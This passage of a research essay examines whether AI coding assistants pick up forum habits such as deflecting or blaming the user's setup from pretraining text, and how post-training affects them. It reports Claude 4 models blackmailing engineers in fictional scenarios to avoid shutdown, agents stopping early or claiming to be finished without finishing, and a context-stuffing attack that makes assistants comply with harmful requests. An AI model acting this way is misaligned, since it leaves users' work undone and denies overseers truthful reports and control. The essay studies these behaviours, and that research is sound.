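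Technical forum text might make up roughly 0.6% of the corpus, or 60 billion tokens in a training run of 10 trillion. This estimate assumes that about 7% of forum text is technical, because pages about software, software development and hardware make up about 7% of the corpus, and Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format were almost independent. The true share is probably higher, since question-and-answer sites cover programming more heavily than the web as a whole does.

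Developers also add some forum text deliberately. Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus built by Soldaini and colleagues, includes 89 billion tokens from Reddit, or 2.9%. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects openly licensed text from 30 sources, including Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions and chat logs from channels about the Ubuntu operating system. Developers have commonly used the Ubuntu logs for years. *The Pile* (2021) included them as examples of spontaneous, real-time human interaction, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) explains that conversations between people should be useful because so many models are used in chat applications.

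A source can make up a different share of a model's training than of the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues gave more weight to sources that produced better models, and repeated some up to six times in a run of one trillion tokens. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of formats that would do best on two standard tests. The mixture they found contained 2.8% question-and-answer forums, three and a half times their natural share. A developer who wants high test scores therefore has a reason to add this kind of text.

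Even a small share of forum threads in the training data could be enough for the claim to hold, because the claim is about what helpers do after several fixes have failed. Suppose that 1,000 threads in a corpus reach a third failed fix. In 300 of them a helper then deflects, in 200 somebody solves the problem, and the other 500 go silent. A model trained on all 1,000 would learn that the chance of deflection at that point is about 30%. Adding a billion cooking pages to the corpus would hardly change that estimate, but removing some of the 1,000 threads would.

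### What happens to a thread before training

The two filters in the table have opposite effects on discussion forums. FineWeb-Edu rates pages for educational value and roughly halves the forums' share. DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. It raises the share of discussion forums by half and triples that of question-and-answer forums. Selecting for text that resembles an AI assistant's answers would presumably favour threads with a full, confident answer over threads of one-line guesses, but Wettig and colleagues did not check whether the remaining threads had solved anyone's problem.

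Developers must also decide what counts as one document, because a model learns to predict text only from what comes before it in the same document. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) describes another corpus that uses GitHub but treats the discussions there quite differently than the Common Pile does.

| Text | One training document | Order of moves | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | One post or one comment | Lost | Soldaini and colleagues |
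| Stack Exchange | A question with all its answers and comments | Partly kept | Kandpal and colleagues |
| GitHub | An issue or proposed change with its comments | Kept | Kandpal and colleagues |
| Ubuntu chat | One channel's messages for one day | Kept, but conversations overlap | Kandpal and colleagues |
| GitHub | An issue's title and opening text | Lost | *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* |

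Soldaini and colleagues decided to split up the Reddit threads after training models with 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of the data: one with every post and comment separate, one with the comments joined into a dialogue but the opening post separate, and one with whole threads. The models trained on separate posts and comments scored best. The researchers suspect that the artificial formatting they used to join the pieces lowered the other models' scores. Their tests covered things like science questions and common sense, so the result doesn't show that whole threads are worse for learning conversation. A model trained on separate posts and comments could learn how people deflect but not when they do it, because it would read "maybe it's your drivers" with no sign of whether that was the first suggestion or the fifth.

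Kandpal and colleagues kept Stack Exchange's display order for answers, with the accepted answer first and the others ranked by votes. In a solved thread, the fix therefore comes before the weaker attempts. This is almost the reverse of the help-forum script, in which several fixes fail before somebody deflects. The script could still appear in the comments beneath each answer, where an asker might report that a fix didn't work and the helper might try again.

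The GitHub discussions in the Common Pile are a more likely source, because they keep each issue together with its comments and resemble the bug trackers where developers write "works for me". The Common Pile excludes comments by bots, so a model would see few automatic closing notices. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* filters much more heavily, keeping only the 108.1 million issues and proposed changes, out of 590.7 million, that had received some response. But each document in its corpus contains only the title and the opening text, not the replies. A model trained on it would learn how people describe problems but not how helpers respond.

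Some rules for cleaning text also remove many of the replies that could teach a model forum habits. Soldaini and colleagues dropped Reddit comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three votes. "Sorry, that code doesn't fail", a reply that Mondal and colleagues quoted from Stack Overflow, has 29 characters. Soldaini and colleagues note that low scores are more common deep inside a thread, which is where a fourth failed fix or a resigned last message would usually appear.

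They removed any web page paragraph that exactly repeated an earlier one or did not end in punctuation. This would remove nearly all copies of a stock phrase such as "No further feedback, closing." where it formed its own paragraph, but slightly reworded versions would remain. Kandpal and colleagues instead removed whole documents that were near-copies of others, so a stock phrase could appear in any number of different threads in their corpus.

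Training may also split long threads into pieces. In the main training runs by Kandpal and colleagues, the model processed 4,096 tokens at a time. A typical thread of three posts fits easily, but a piece from the end of a very long thread would not include the original question. Commercial models, which can process more than 100,000 tokens of a session, have presumably trained on longer pieces at some stage.

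A developer who kept only accepted answers would remove most failed exchanges, including all 300 deflections and all 500 silences in the 1,000 imaginary threads. On Stack Overflow, the rule would exclude the 47% of questions that had no accepted answer in 2019, along with every answer the asker did not accept on the rest. The model would train on questions followed directly by answers that worked. Few of these threads would show a fix failing, so the model could not learn from them to deflect after a failure or to recover from one as a good helper does. A few failures would remain, because askers sometimes accept an answer that amounts to "this can't be done".

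Neither Dolma nor the Common Pile uses such a rule. *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) describes training a model on a complete, unfiltered copy of Flashback, a large Swedish forum. The training text kept the quotations that users put in their replies, so it showed which post each reply was answering.

### Why predicting a thread involves its participants

Suppose a model has to predict what a helper will write after a fix has failed. Careful helpers deflect at this point 10% of the time and hurried ones 50% of the time, and 30% of helpers are careful. If the model knows nothing else about the helper, its best estimate of the chance of deflection is

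0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38.

Earlier in the thread, however, this helper asked for the exact version number. Careful helpers do that 60% of the time and hurried ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the helper is careful rises from 30% to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72,

and the chance of deflection falls to about 21%. A model that took no account of who was writing would still predict 38% and would be less accurate. Since pretraining rewards accurate prediction, it pushes a model to keep track of what sort of person is writing, even though nobody labels the helpers as careful or hurried.

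Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story they gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model had to combine what David wanted with what Linda didn't know. The researchers argue that forum discussions require the same ability, but they did not test it on support threads.

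### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues published the persona selection model in February 2026. It extends this kind of updating from a single thread to the whole of training. Pretraining gives the model a range of possible characters, some more probable than others. Post-training then provides evidence about which of them the Assistant is. If the model trains on a reply y to an input x, the probability of each possible character h changes according to

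P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Characters who would have given that reply become more probable, and the others become less so. Marks and colleagues stress that the result is still a range of possible Assistants, and that the text in the context keeps changing their probabilities. They use this to explain an attack in which someone fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, after which the real assistant complies too. The examples are strong evidence about what sort of assistant is speaking.

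The context can do this even without post-training. Askell and colleagues reported in 2021 that a base model behaved as a rudimentary assistant after reading fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

Some of their evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. A person who used those names would probably have lived when there were 38 states. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code expressed a desire to harm people. This mostly stopped when the training examples included a request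 for insecure code, presumably because a character who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions.

The insecure-code result is easier to explain afterward than it would have been to predict. Most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced, so a sloppy but friendly Assistant would have fit the persona selection model equally well. The bird names are better evidence, because it is hard to think of a common type of modern writer who would use them.

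Assistants also sometimes behave as though they were human. When asked why people crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person and said it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Developers probably didn't train the models to give either response, so the models were more likely drawing on human characters from pretraining.

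The example closest to the claim about forums comes from Google's Gemini models, which sometimes express extreme distress when they struggle with difficult coding tasks. Marks and colleagues think post-training is unlikely to have taught this, since some of Gemini's emotional responses seem to make its work worse. A simpler explanation is that the model predicts how a person would react after failing repeatedly. If so, a human response to failure has carried over from ordinary text into technical work, which is the kind of transfer the claim requires. But distress is a different response from deflection, since a distressed programmer might either give up or keep working until the tests pass.

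Interpretability research, which examines the computations inside a model, supports the view that the Assistant shares its traits with characters from pretraining. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to match a recognisable concept. Features found in a base model usually still work after post-training. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features that were active when people in ordinary text were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they strengthened one of these features, the Assistant behaved that way. Another team found that a feature linked to harmful behaviour in GPT-4o was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

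Marks and colleagues note that this evidence may be biased. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than features it develops later, so the findings may overrepresent reused features. Post-training adds some new features, but in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

The characters that research has linked to the Assistant also don't obviously match the people in unsolved threads. Features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active when an assistant talks to a user, and the study of the Assistant Axis places the Assistant close to helpful, professional people. A forum volunteer who has run out of ideas may be helpful too, but so far there is no particular reason to think that forum helpers contributed more to the Assistant than, say, telephone support staff in novels or consultants in published interviews.

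Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains. At one extreme, the language model has its own goals and merely plays the Assistant. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters. They don't think current evidence settles the matter. They also discuss mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and suggest that these occur when the language model simulates a competent Assistant but lacks the ability to do so accurately. That may well be right, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any behaviour that doesn't fit a human character could count as a failed simulation.

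### Is the habit a character or a sequence of moves?

For an assistant to inherit a habit of deflecting more often late in a session, the model must have learned something about how forum threads progress, not only that some helpers are lazy. If the Assistant had inherited only a little of that laziness, it would deflect about as often early in a session as late. A pattern in how threads progress could apply to any helper, however kind or hard-working.

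These possibilities make different predictions, which invented probabilities can illustrate.

| What the model has learned | Chance of deflection after one failed fix | After three failed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried helpers deflect | 40% for a hurried helper, 5% for a patient one | The same |
| Threads end in deflection after repeated failure | 5% for both | 40% for both |

A model could easily learn some of each. The difference matters because post-training works mainly on the Assistant's character. Training that favours patience and helpfulness makes the model less likely to play a hurried character, but patient and helpful people also send askers elsewhere after three failed fixes. A model could therefore play a thoroughly helpful Assistant and still expect the conversation to end with a referral, unless post-training also removes that expectation.

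However, a change late in the thread would not be enough to show that a model had learned a script, because each failed fix is also evidence about the helper. After three bad suggestions, a reader may reasonably conclude that the helper doesn't know much about the subject, and a model that tracks character would update in the same direction. It might then predict deflection because the helper seems incompetent, without having learned any fixed sequence. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing threads in which the first three fixes fail for reasons no expert could have foreseen. If deflection still became more likely, the model would probably be responding to the number of failures.

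Marks and colleagues suggest that a language model might simulate the Assistant as a character in a larger story, and that the story might take an unwelcome direction. Their example is a plot like that of the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which an Assistant is helpful at first and later becomes corrupted. The change would come from the story rather than from any plan of the Assistant's. The same idea applies to a far more ordinary story, the unsolved support thread, in which a sincere helper tries three things and then the asker has to contact the vendor.

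The researchers offer this as a possibility and have little direct evidence for it. In one experiment that bears on it indirectly, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would work out a simple dice probability, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude had to continue it. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this experiment, the base model usually gave both results about equal probability.

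One explanation Marks and colleagues consider is that the post-trained model has learned to predict events that go the way the Assistant would like. Another is that the Assistant's preferences affect whatever text the model writes. If the first explanation is right, post-training can change which events the model predicts as well as the Assistant's character. In a failing support thread, that might make a solution more likely than it was in the original forum text. But if the Assistant preferred easy tasks, the model might predict that the conversation would end sooner.

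The most direct test would be to give a base model real support threads, cut off after one, two or three failed fixes, and count how often its next reply deflects. Researchers would need to compare that rate with the real helpers' rate, and check whether it changes when they make the helper sound more patient. They could then present the same events as a record of terminal commands and error messages to see whether the pattern still appears.

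### Can anyone trace a deflection back to a forum?

Suppose a coding assistant writes "this looks like an issue with your local configuration" after three failed fixes. The simplest way to look for the source is to search the training data for the same words. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a system that looks up token sequences of any length in a corpus of a trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended the tracing of model outputs to trillions of training tokens. Such a search needs access to the corpus, so outsiders cannot run it on the data behind Claude or ChatGPT.

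Even with access to the training data, a match would be weak evidence. The phrase about local configuration probably appears in manuals, emails and bug reports as well as on forums, so a match would not show which copies influenced the model. The lack of a match would be just as hard to interpret, because an assistant could follow a discourse script while using words that appear nowhere in the training data.

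Influence functions come closer to testing the claim. They estimate how much a model's output would change if a particular training document had been given more or less weight. Wettig and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to find the pretraining documents that mattered most for factual knowledge and for mathematical reasoning. Researchers could apply the same method to a deflection. If unsolved threads raised its probability more than manuals or solved threads did, and the effect grew with the number of failed fixes, that would support the claim. However, the estimates are approximate, and Kandpal and colleagues describe tracing predictions to the training text that influenced them as a problem researchers are still working on.

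Changing the training data would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train one model on whole support threads and another on the same threads without the failed endings, then compare how the two continue a new thread after several failed fixes. At a small scale, this need not take much computing. To study the effects of different formats, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters each, using about 360 hours of processor time in total. Their tests measured knowledge and common sense, so they don't show how extra forum text affects a model's behaviour as a helper. Models that small could not carry out a long coding task, but they could show whether a model learns the order of moves in a thread at all.

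## Does post-training remove habits learned from web text?

Post-training can make a habit very rare in the situations it covers, but the model may still show the habit in other situations. No known study has followed forum habits from pretraining through post-training. The closest experiments did this with toxic language and with text about misbehaving AI. Surprisingly, some models trained on more of such text behaved better after post-training than models trained on less.

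### What each kind of training does to a habit

Suppose a base model deflects 30% of the time after three failed fixes and otherwise keeps working. Developers have three main ways to change that rate.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example dialogues. For each prompt x and example reply y, it adjusts the model to lower −log P(y | x), which makes the example reply more probable. Probabilities must add up to one, so other replies become less probable overall, even if no example shows a deflection. If many examples contain three failed fixes, and the assistant keeps working in 98% of them and deflects in the rest, the model's deflection rate in that situation will move towards 2%. If the examples all end after the first or second fix, they give the model no direct evidence about what to do after the third.

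Preference training uses pairs of replies in which a person or another model has preferred one to the other. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases the quantity

[log P(preferred | x) − log P₀(preferred | x)] − [log P(rejected | x) − log P₀(rejected | x)],

where P₀ is the model before this training. DPO therefore pushes directly against the rejected reply, but this discourages deflection only if the rejected replies deflect more often than the preferred ones. If both replies suggest contacting the vendor and the rater picks the clearer one, the pair does nothing to discourage deflection.

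In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, such as code that passes its tests. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal result is then

P(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that continuing to work earns an average reward of 0.5, deflecting earns 0, and β is 0.1. The deflection rate falls from 30% to about 0.3%, which is very rare but not zero. If the task is so hard that the model fails whatever it does, both choices earn nothing and the rate stays at 30%.

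The same problem affects group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls the most commonly used RL algorithm for agents. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all score zero, even if one gave up at step five and another was one bug away from a solution, so the model learns nothing from the task.

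GRPO also gives the whole attempt one score. If an agent wrongly blames the user's settings for a side problem but still passes the tests, training reinforces the blame along with the fix.

### Why a habit can survive where training seldom goes

A model uses the same parameters in every situation, so training in one situation also affects its behaviour in similar ones. But the effect may be weak in situations very different from the training.

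Suppose that, when stuck, an assistant deflects 1% of the time in familiar situations and 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. A developer tests it on 1,000 short dialogues in which it gets stuck, only five of them unfamiliar. It deflects in about 11 dialogues, or 1.1%. In long sessions, half of the situations in which it gets stuck might be unfamiliar, and it would then deflect 15.5% of the time. The short test would give the developer almost no sign of this higher rate.

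The hundredth step of a failing task is likely to be unlike a model's training examples, partly because long attempts are expensive to run. Xi and colleagues limited their training attempts to between 5 and 30 turns, depending on the task, whereas the longest everyday sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded included well over a thousand tool calls. Commercial developers presumably train on much longer attempts, but each failing session builds up its own history of edits and errors, which no training example will match closely. As RL improves a model's performance on its training tasks, the model also fails less often and so gets less practice at handling failure.

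Anthropic has described a case in which training for chats did not carry over to work with tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The scenarios gave the models tools and let them act, but nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was this gap in coverage, which left Claude "reverting to its pretraining prior" and doing what it had learned to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

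The researchers changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and the model misbehaved more often when the AI wasn't called Claude. They also trained a base model on new stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them specifically about blackmail, and it misbehaved less after the same chat training. A larger set of stories and other documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results show that what a model has learned about how AIs behave affects what it does as an agent, but not that old science fiction was the original cause of the misbehaviour, since the new stories could have reduced it whatever its source.

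The researchers also found that further RL improved the models' behaviour, and took this as evidence that post-training had not caused the problem. But this RL used only harmlessness tasks, so the improvement is little evidence about whether training on coding or other work had contributed.

Training on scenarios that resembled the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received broader training. Some chat training did carry over to agentic tests. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of chats in which an assistant advised users about ethical dilemmas, without using tools, cut its misbehaviour in those tests from 22% to about 1%.

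Training can therefore change what a model does in situations the training didn't include. If a model learned from short dialogues why it should check before blaming the user's code, it might still check at step 100 of a long session. Current assistants may not have learned this, and how they behave in a fictional crisis involving blackmail is weak evidence of how they handle a failing test suite.

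### Does post-training select behaviours or build them?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it the right format. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) explains that the hypothesis implied as few as 1,000 carefully chosen examples could produce a well-aligned assistant. If the hypothesis is correct, post-training would leave the model able to imitate both patient troubleshooters and helpers who give up, and would only determine which it imitates.

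Later work supported this for style but not for ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style and format stopped improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more examples. It also found that post-training helped models learn new facts. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* similarly found that, in a model of about a billion parameters, a little SFT was enough to teach the form of an answer, and RL then improved the reasoning.

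*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea more precise. It measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can use the model to achieve a given level of performance. When the model had only been pretrained, strong performance often required a program of megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach performance that pretraining already made possible, but it need not remove other behaviours the model learned in pretraining.

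Deflection involves both style and ability. A phrase such as "best left for a follow-up" is style, and a hundred training examples might be enough to change it. Thinking of a fourth fix after three have failed takes ability. A more able assistant also gets stuck less often, so the habit can seem to have gone even if the assistant is just as likely to deflect once it is stuck. For example, if the share of sessions with three failed fixes falls from 20% to 5%, and the assistant still deflects in 30% of those, deflections fall from 6% of all sessions to 1.5%.

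Other findings suggest that behaviours from pretraining are hard to erase. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviours from earlier fine-tuning, while those from pretraining were far more robust. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research showing that RL on a model's own attempts favours solutions close to the base model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that problematic groups of words in base models remained after post-training, and cites a finding that RL changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters. That figure is weak evidence about habits, because changing a small share of the parameters can have a large effect on behaviour.

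The best argument on the other side is that large-scale RL can directly train a model not to give up. If a coding agent earns a reward only when its code passes the tests, it earns nothing by stopping early on a task it could have solved. Over thousands of tasks, it might develop routines that are rare on any forum, such as checking whether a failing test also fails on the original code before blaming that code. The changes can be large. In experiments by Xi and colleagues, RL on simulated household tasks raised a small model's success rate on them from 13% to 92%.

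RL may also make new behaviour last. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a model on harmful examples, one from before and one from after RL that rewarded beneficial traits. Averaged over three broad tests of alignment, the version with RL lost 0.26 points less than the other. The RL version had also received much more training, so the difference may come from RL in general rather than from rewarding those traits. Either explanation would be evidence against the idea that post-training always changes the base model only superficially.

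Researchers still disagree about whether RL creates new ways of reasoning. *EvoLM* (2025) describes one study in which RL amplified behaviours from pretraining and another that cast doubt on whether it adds anything fundamentally new. The answer matters less for forum habits because pretraining text already includes people who keep debugging until they find the fault, so RL doesn't have to invent an alternative to deflection. If RL made that persistence dominant even in long failing sessions, users would hardly ever see deflection, although the habit would still exist in the model.

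### Experiments that change the pretraining text

To find out what survives post-training, researchers can pretrain models on different text and then give them all the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses higher-quality text. One model received the usual amount of text about AI, and another received very little. Two more received the usual text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

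The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one good and one bad action. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
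| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations for SFT and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. Differences in pretraining text still affected the models' behavior afterwards. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on the usual text chose the bad action 34% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added good examples.

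The bad examples, however, did not have the lasting effect that the claim about forums would predict. They raised the base model's rate of choosing the bad action only from 45% to 51%, and only in the situations they covered. Both rates are close to the 50% that random choice would give, so neither suggests a strong tendency. After post-training, the model with added bad examples chose the bad action less often than the model with the usual text.

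Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found the same pattern with text from a real forum. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, up to 25% of the total. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

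| Stage | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| After SFT and DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Training on 4chan made the base model more toxic, but after post-training it was less toxic than the model that had never trained on 4chan. The researchers think the 4chan examples gave the model a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which later training could suppress more easily. In support of this, simple classifiers that examined the model's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan. The reduction in toxicity after post-training was smaller with 20% 4chan data than with 10%.

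If forum habits work the same way, deflection might be easier to train out of a model whose training data includes many unsolved threads. But deflection is harder to recognise than abuse, because the same words can be an unfounded excuse or a correct diagnosis. A model may not form a single clear concept of the bad cases, and raters may not notice them.

A low score on a toxicity test also doesn't show that the behaviour has gone. Li and colleagues describe earlier research in which DPO bypassed the mechanism that produced toxic text but left it in place, and fairly simple changes inside the model brought the toxicity back. Testing the claim about forums would mean checking whether a long session could bring back deflection in a similar way. None of these experiments included long sessions.

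The stage at which a model learns something also matters. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the final model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. They also report that some ways of adding bad examples late left models worse even after post-training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. Both had learned a target behaviour through SFT, but one had first trained on documents about it. That version lost much less of the behaviour during later training on unrelated material. This was a single run, and the later training wasn't meant to remove the behaviour. Still, the stage at which developers add forum text may matter as much as the amount.

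The results of Tice and colleagues apply to forum habits only indirectly. Their documents described what AIs do, whereas forum threads show what people do. Each set contained about 2,800 documents for each situation it covered. For forum habits to carry over, a model would have to generalise from human helpers to an AI assistant, and from threads about printers or video players to work in a terminal. In these experiments, bad examples didn't even carry over to other questions about AI.

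The post-training also had little to do with the behaviour tested. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and requests for dangerous information, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The experiment therefore shows that effects of pretraining can last when post-training seldom addresses them. Post-training may also seldom address the hundredth step of a failing task, so habits from web text could last there too. The experiment doesn't show that such effects would survive training aimed directly at them, and the researchers did not use RL.

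### What happens when agents train on poor examples

Unlike the experiments on toxicity and text about AI, *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) tracked the effects of poor examples through RL on tasks with many steps. Men, Jin and colleagues pretrained small models from scratch on an artificial crafting game. To make a target item, the model had to combine materials in the right order, and some targets needed intermediate items first. Short tasks took up to five steps, middle ones six to eight, and long ones nine or more, with a limit of 20 steps.

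In the good training examples, the player worked backwards from the target to find out what it needed, while in the poor ones it chose materials directly from the inventory, without a plan. The researchers varied the ratio of good examples to poor ones, then tried two kinds of post-training: GRPO, with a reward only for finishing the task, and on-policy distillation, in which a better teacher model evaluates every token of the student's own attempts. The table shows average success across short, middle and long tasks, with post-training on long tasks.

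| Good to poor patterns in pretraining | Before post-training | After GRPO | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good only | 79.3% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| 4 to 4 | 26.1% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| 4 to 8 | 15.2% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

Neither GRPO nor distillation came close to reversing the effect of the poor patterns. With twice as many poor patterns as good ones, the model never completed a long task before post-training, and GRPO on long tasks did not help. When almost every attempt fails, GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures, and the researchers found that its updates could shrink to zero. Distillation did better because the teacher could correct individual steps even in a failed attempt, but the model still completed only about 5% of long tasks.

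Training with GRPO on short tasks raised this model's average success to 22.6%. The researchers describe RL as selecting patterns that the model already learned in pretraining. They knew the good patterns were in the data for this artificial game because they had put them there. The explanation is harder to test on a commercial model, because nobody can easily check whether its pretraining data contained the good patterns.

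The total amount of training data stayed the same, so more poor examples meant fewer good ones, and that loss may have caused some of the damage. The poor examples also had exactly the same format as the test, whereas forum threads and terminal sessions have different formats. The poor examples didn't show anyone giving up. In the one printed in the paper, the player keeps making bad choices until it runs out of steps. The study is good evidence that poor examples can ruin long tasks and that RL may fail to repair the damage, but it offers little evidence about stopping early. Its results may also not apply to a model that already completes many long tasks, because RL would have plenty of successes to reinforce.

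Xi and colleagues tested whether RL in one environment improves a model's performance in others. They used two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five environments: online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, crafting, household tasks and a simple grid world. In the environment where a model had trained, its success rate rose by an average of about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other environments, the average gains were only 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

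Training sometimes did harm, as when the larger model's success rate at shopping fell from 29% to 10% after it trained in the grid world. The researchers attribute the drop to the model's reliance on the list of available actions that the grid world provided at each step. If persistence transfers as poorly as these skills did, an agent could learn to persist at one kind of task and still stop early on another. However, commercial developers train larger models on far more varied tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety helps. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based training improved behaviour in agentic tests, although the model didn't need the tools in those chats.

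Xi and colleagues also used an AI model to sort their agents' failures into eight types. One type, "Termination Protocol Failure", includes both stopping before the task is complete and failing to issue the command that ends a completed task, and the researchers give no separate figure for early stopping. They report that more than 10% of failures in every environment involved an agent that became confident of its answer and didn't check further. They observed this after RL but don't give the same breakdown for the original models, so we can't tell whether RL caused the overconfidence or failed to remove it. When one agent trained on household tasks had to answer questions with a search engine, it repeated nearly the same search over and over instead of giving up, and never found the answer.

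## What do assistants actually do in long working sessions?

Assistants show all three habits, but the quality of the evidence varies. The best evidence is for setup-blaming, which researchers have counted under controlled conditions in models from late 2026. The evidence for deflection comes almost entirely from developers describing their own work. Developers' accounts of assistants giving up conflict with the measurements, which mostly show agents carrying on for too long.

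A measurement records how often something happened out of a known number of chances. A developer report describes the experience of one person or company over days or weeks, usually without giving the number of chances. An anecdote is a single incident or impression.

### Stopping early

In 2025 Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model kept track of how much room was left in its context. When the model estimated that it was near the limit, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, often with plenty of room remaining. Cognition added reminders to the prompt that there was no need to wrap up early. It also switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token context but used only 200,000 tokens. The model then never came close to the limit it was tracking and worked normally.

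This is a developer report, though the second change worked, which supports Cognition's explanation. But the cue was a shrinking context, not a series of failed fixes, and help forums have no equivalent. On a disk-moving puzzle, *Lost in Context* (2026) attributes most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures to lack of ability, and most of those by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 to explicit disengagement.

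*Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that builds something, runs the quick checks, takes a screenshot, writes a summary and stops. Meiklejohn thinks the agent works only until it can plausibly claim to have finished. Meiklejohn wrote 52 new guardrails in 14 days, each in response to a specific incident. This count indicates how much trouble one developer had, but not how many of the incidents were early stops or how many tasks went well.

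The best measurements suggest the opposite. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a read-only folder or a missing library. Eight models had up to 80 steps per attempt. For each obstacle, the paper defined what an agent would have to see before it could reasonably conclude that it needed outside help.

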